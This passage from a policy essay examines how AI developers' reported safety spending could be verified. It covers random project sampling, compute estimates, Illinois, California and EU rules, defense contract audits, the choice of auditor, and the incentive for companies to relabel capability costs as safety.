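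Framework costs also leave out much of what people want to know. A framework for releasing current models need not require basic research on controlling much smarter ones, which was the subject of the 2023 pledge. Spending can also fall without any loss of safety, for example if better detectors catch just as much while cutting the computing that monitoring adds from 20 to 10 percent.

The sample statement could therefore report framework costs and registered projects on separate lines. Suppose the developer spent $40 million on pure safety work, with $15 million going to work that frameworks required and $20 million to registered projects. Outsiders could check 3.5 percentage points of the 4 percent claim against a document from outside the accounts, and the remaining half point would depend on the company's own classification.

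As another check, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects labeled non-capability, drawn at random in proportion to the computing each used. If a fifth of the computing under that label belonged to capability work, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is about 0.1 percent. If a twentieth did, the chance would be about 21 percent. Readers would also have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which is hard when the developer wrote the description.

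The total also needs an independent check. If the developer reclassified a $200 million training run as product work and left it out, its $40 million of safety spending would rise from 4 percent of $1 billion to 5 percent of $800 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the computing that five large developers use for research and for inference, including rented capacity. A reported total far below such an estimate would be a reason to ask what the company had left out. The estimates cannot show how much of the research was for safety.

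## Who could require and audit AI safety accounts

Registered projects, random samples and an independent estimate of total computing would all make a safety figure easier to check, but only if the developer cooperates. A defense contractor accepts the audit clause to win the contract, and if it then withholds its time sheets, the contracting officer can refuse to pay its bills. An AI developer that pays for its own safety research bills no one for it, so it loses no money by keeping its records closed, and there is no price to adjust if its figure is wrong.

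### Giving developers a reason

The most direct substitute is a statute. Congress or a state could require developers above a certain size to publish a yearly account of their safety spending and could fine those that published false ones. Such a law would probably face a free speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced the companies to speak on controversial questions. A spending law would be easier to defend if it required only total computing costs, because the total is a plain fact. Making companies explain which work they regard as safety work is closer to the requirement the court blocked.

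A state could also bar developers from operating there unless they provide the accounts. Losing a whole market is a more serious threat than a fine, but its severity may make officials hesitate to carry it out over an accounting dispute.

Governments that buy AI could require safety accounts in their contracts. A developer that knowingly certified false figures to win a sale might then face a False Claims Act suit, even over an ordinary commercial subscription. The loss would be hard to prove, though, because the government would have received the software it paid for. Another obstacle is the Defense Department's September 2026 memorandum, which tells officials not to require new accounting systems.

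Investors can already sue a company that sells shares to the public over important false statements in its registration document, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. Anthropic has filed such a document, so it could be sued over a false safety-spending percentage in it. But a developer that overstated its safety spending may have spent more on its products than it claimed, and many shareholders would not mind. The law also covers only what a company chooses to state, so its lawyers' safest advice is to leave the percentage out.

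Voluntary agreements are the easiest kind both to arrange and to abandon. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power was voluntary, so when senators asked about it a year later, the company could promise to honor it without producing any accounts.

### What the new laws cover

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these requires a developer to report what it spends on safety.

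| Instrument | Outside check on the developer | Subject of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| California SB 813 | Verification organizations, if the developer wants one | Risks of an AI system or model |
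| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Compliance with duties on risk, security and documentation |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work |

Among the states, Illinois comes closest to requiring audits of AI safety accounts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier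 AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind, with no equivalent in California or New York law.

The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and incident response. Spending, staff numbers and computing for safety work are not among them. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible. An auditor could reasonably ask whether those people have the budget to do their job, but the report does not have to state the amount.

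The Act could still cover a spending figure if a developer volunteered one. If a company wrote into its framework that it would devote 10 percent of its research computing to safety, it would have to do so, and the auditor would have to check. This also gives developers a good reason to leave the number out. A company that regretted including it could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

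The Illinois General Assembly also banned materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could include claims about safety spending. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that counts all its shared work as safety could use this exemption to defend a claim of 24 percent, even if another developer with identical spending claimed 4 percent. Unless a company has published its definition of safety spending, the ban will apply to little besides invented figures.

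The most useful provision is an Illinois filing requirement. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly "disclosure statement" with its emergency management agency. The Act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the Agency." Read literally, that phrase would let the agency add a question about safety spending without a new law. A developer would argue that the list shows the legislature meant only that kind of information, and a court might well agree. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is also small, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

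California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties common to such laws as transparency reports, descriptions of models, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports, all of which an auditor could examine without seeing a developer's financial records.

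Two further California laws, both from September 2026, concern the people and organizations that would check AI systems. The first, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers, according to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It does not require developers to hire an auditor. The second, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a process for selecting "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator McNerney's office describes its framework as voluntary.

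Developers lack a reason to open their records, but an early version of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), might have persuaded them to open many. If one of the designated bodies had certified a developer's model, courts hearing lawsuits over personal injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The digest of the enacted law contains no such presumption.

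The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to judge whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

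Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so in 2025. Measure 8.2 of its safety chapter commits signatories to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The Commission could therefore ask any of the three companies how much computing power its risk teams received. It would have no percentage to compare the answer with, since the code requires only that resources be appropriate, and it would have to keep business secrets confidential. Research on controlling much more capable future models might also fall outside the measure.

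The White House accord of September 29, 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company's result would depend on whether its controls work, not on how much it spent on them.

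The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt a shared method for counting safety spending without waiting for a legislature. In its present form, the accord will not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in its place only if that document requires equivalent independent audits.

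### AI companies' defense contracts

The Defense Department announced a $200 million award to OpenAI's public sector subsidiary in June 2025, and awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month. A cost-reimbursement contract of that size would now bring full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, and might give DCAA access to the developer's books.

These awards almost certainly do not provide one. The department's announcement describes OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype "other transaction agreement." Congress lets the department use such agreements, which are not procurement contracts, partly to attract companies that would otherwise avoid military work. The standards and most purchasing rules do not apply to them. The commercial exemption has the same effect when the department buys a developer's ordinary product.

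Under the law on prototype agreements, section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the parties' records. But the requirement does not apply to a company that has not given any government body audit access under another agreement in the past year, which is true of many newcomers.

If a developer nevertheless accepted a $120 million cost-reimbursement contract, it would have to file a Disclosure Statement, and CAS 420 would require it to record the costs of its own research by project. Auditors would then see more than any outsider can now. The developer could limit what they see by placing the contract in a separate subsidiary, whose records would show only its own projects and any research costs headquarters charged to it. DCAA auditors would check whether the contract bore a fair share of these costs. They would have no reason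 to ask if a project made AI safer, because that would not change the bill, and secrecy rules would stop the government from publishing their findings.

One way to qualify for a prototype agreement offers a better model. A traditional defense contractor can pay at least a third of the project's cost itself, which gives the government a reason to check the company's own spending. A public body could fund safety research in the same way. If it paid $20 million toward a $30 million program and the developer promised the other $10 million, the developer would risk losing the public money by not spending its share. The auditors would also have an agreed description of the work to check the costs against, but they would learn nothing about the rest of the developer's research budget.

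### Choosing an auditor

Developers could answer to a government agency, licensed private firms, or outside evaluators who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

| | Government agency | Licensed private auditors | Embedded evaluators |
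|---|---|---|---|
| Access | As wide as the law allows, possibly with subpoenas | What a law or the engagement contract grants | Daily contact with staff, on terms the company agrees to |
| Skill | Cost accounting at DCAA, less knowledge of AI | Accounting at large firms, AI at some small ones | AI research, little accounting |
| Independence | No fee from the developer, but exposed to politics | The developer usually chooses and pays | Depends on who pays, and on how long they stay |
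| Cost | Taxpayers, or fees on developers | Developers | Developers, or the evaluators' own funders |
| Secrecy | Legal penalties for leaks, but public records laws apply | Confidentiality agreements | Confidentiality agreements, with the most secrets to protect |

DCAA has the most relevant experience, but its audit rights come from defense contracts and its workforce has been shrinking. A new public auditor would need its own legal authority and would compete with developers for people who understand the developers' work. Money is less of an obstacle, since Illinois already charges each large developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering its Act, and other governments could fund an auditor the same way.

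Whether private firms could do the audits was disputed in Illinois. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told colleagues that both boutique firms and large international accounting firms could audit compliance with safety frameworks, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A spending audit needs both kinds of firm together, with accountants to trace computing jobs to teams and AI researchers to judge what the jobs were for.

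The Illinois independence rules bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bar fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another the next year. An earlier version of California's registry law barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

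Keeping evidence is a bigger problem. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, but let the developer restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. Some of these limits make sense for files that would help someone steal a model. They would severely hinder an audit of accounts, because an auditor who cannot keep a copy of a computing log cannot later show what the opinion was based on.

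Few outsiders will see the audit evidence. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the state receives full audit reports, but the Act provides for redacted ones. Private firms' audits of defense contractors passed DCAA's checklists, and the Inspector General's staff found their weaknesses only when they went through the evidence. Congress addressed a similar problem in corporate accounting in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of companies' auditors. Neither Illinois nor the White House accord provides for an equivalent inspector of AI audits.

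Embedded evaluators could ask a researcher what an experiment was for on the day it ran, before anyone knew whether it would produce a safety paper or a better product. This would help them classify the work, and neither of the others could do it easily. DCAA's floor checks work because the auditor likewise arrives while the work is being done. The pledges, though, concern oversight of AI development in general and do not extend to the accounts. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also be slow to dispute its figures.

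A workable arrangement would have accountants check the totals and evaluators classify a random sample of projects. A public body would inspect the working papers of both. The published result could give safety's share of spending without any dollar amounts, because a rival that knew a developer spent $50 million on safety, and that this was 5 percent of its budget, could work out that the budget was $1 billion.

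### Costs that move toward safety

A defense contractor gains by charging shared costs to a contract that reimburses them, and an AI developer that publishes its safety spending gains by counting shared costs as safety. In both cases, the auditor's basic test is to look for costs that do not belong in the favored account. But an inflated safety figure does not overcharge anyone, so the developer's rivals are the most likely to object, and they may be inflating their own figures.

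A legal minimum would make this worse. The developer that spends $1,000 million on research computing reports 5 percent as safety when it splits shared work in proportion. If a law required 10 percent, the developer could comply honestly by moving $40 million of computing from capability research to safety research. It could also report the same figure at no cost by relabeling $40 million of its existing capability computing as safety. If the fine matched the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, relabeling would be cheaper even for a company that was certain to be caught.

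Relabeling can also make a developer's financial statements look better. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from customers and spends $5 billion serving them, including $500 million on monitoring their use of its models, for a gross margin of 50 percent. If it reclassifies the monitoring as safety research, the cost of serving customers falls to $4.5 billion and the margin rises to 55 percent. In this case the developer's ordinary auditors would help catch the change, because GAAP separates research from the routine cost of a product already in use, and they would find a $500 million error hard to overlook.

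The rules could also require the developer to prove that each cost belongs in the safety account. In the Sikorsky case, the government had to show that the company's allocation broke the standard, and it lost. A safety account could instead count any cost as capability work by default unless it had a registered project or a written requirement behind it. The resulting figure would be too low for many honest companies, but a reader could treat it as a minimum. Companies that wanted to claim more safety work would also have a reason to keep better records.

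### Whether the figures are worth the trouble

Critics can fairly say that spending is a poor measure of safety. A developer can waste $100 million on useless tests while a clever team finds a serious flaw for $1 million. If the public judged companies by spending, the wasteful one would look better. When outsiders can test a safeguard directly, as the auditors under the accord are supposed to do, they learn more from the test than from its cost.

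Some safety promises are about spending. OpenAI pledged a share of its computing, and only an account of its computing could have shown whether it kept the pledge. Research on controlling future systems may produce nothing testable for years, and until then the resources it receives are among the few things an outsider could check. An auditor could check such a promise without claiming that the spending made AI safer.

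Even without a legal minimum, a published figure would put some pressure on developers to relabel other spending as safety, because journalists would rank companies by it. That pressure already exists, since developers publish percentages when it suits them, using their own definitions. A disclosed method and an outside check would at least make the relabeling visible.

The burden is easier to assess than it was for defense contractors. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that during the debate on the Illinois bill, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so that objection does not fit it. DCAA's incurred cost audits averaged about $385,000, and an audit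 that cost ten times as much would take less than 0.8 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. Preparing the records would cost more, since the company would have to label its computing jobs and its researchers' time, but nobody has published an estimate of that cost.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, raised a better objection. Its representative told Illinois legislators that the state would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News. Spending audits would face the same objection, because reasonable reviewers can disagree about what a training run was for. An auditor could begin with questions that need less judgment, such as whether the reported total includes all of the company's computing and whether this year's method matches last year's. The CAS Board also started with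 consistency, the subject of its first two standards.
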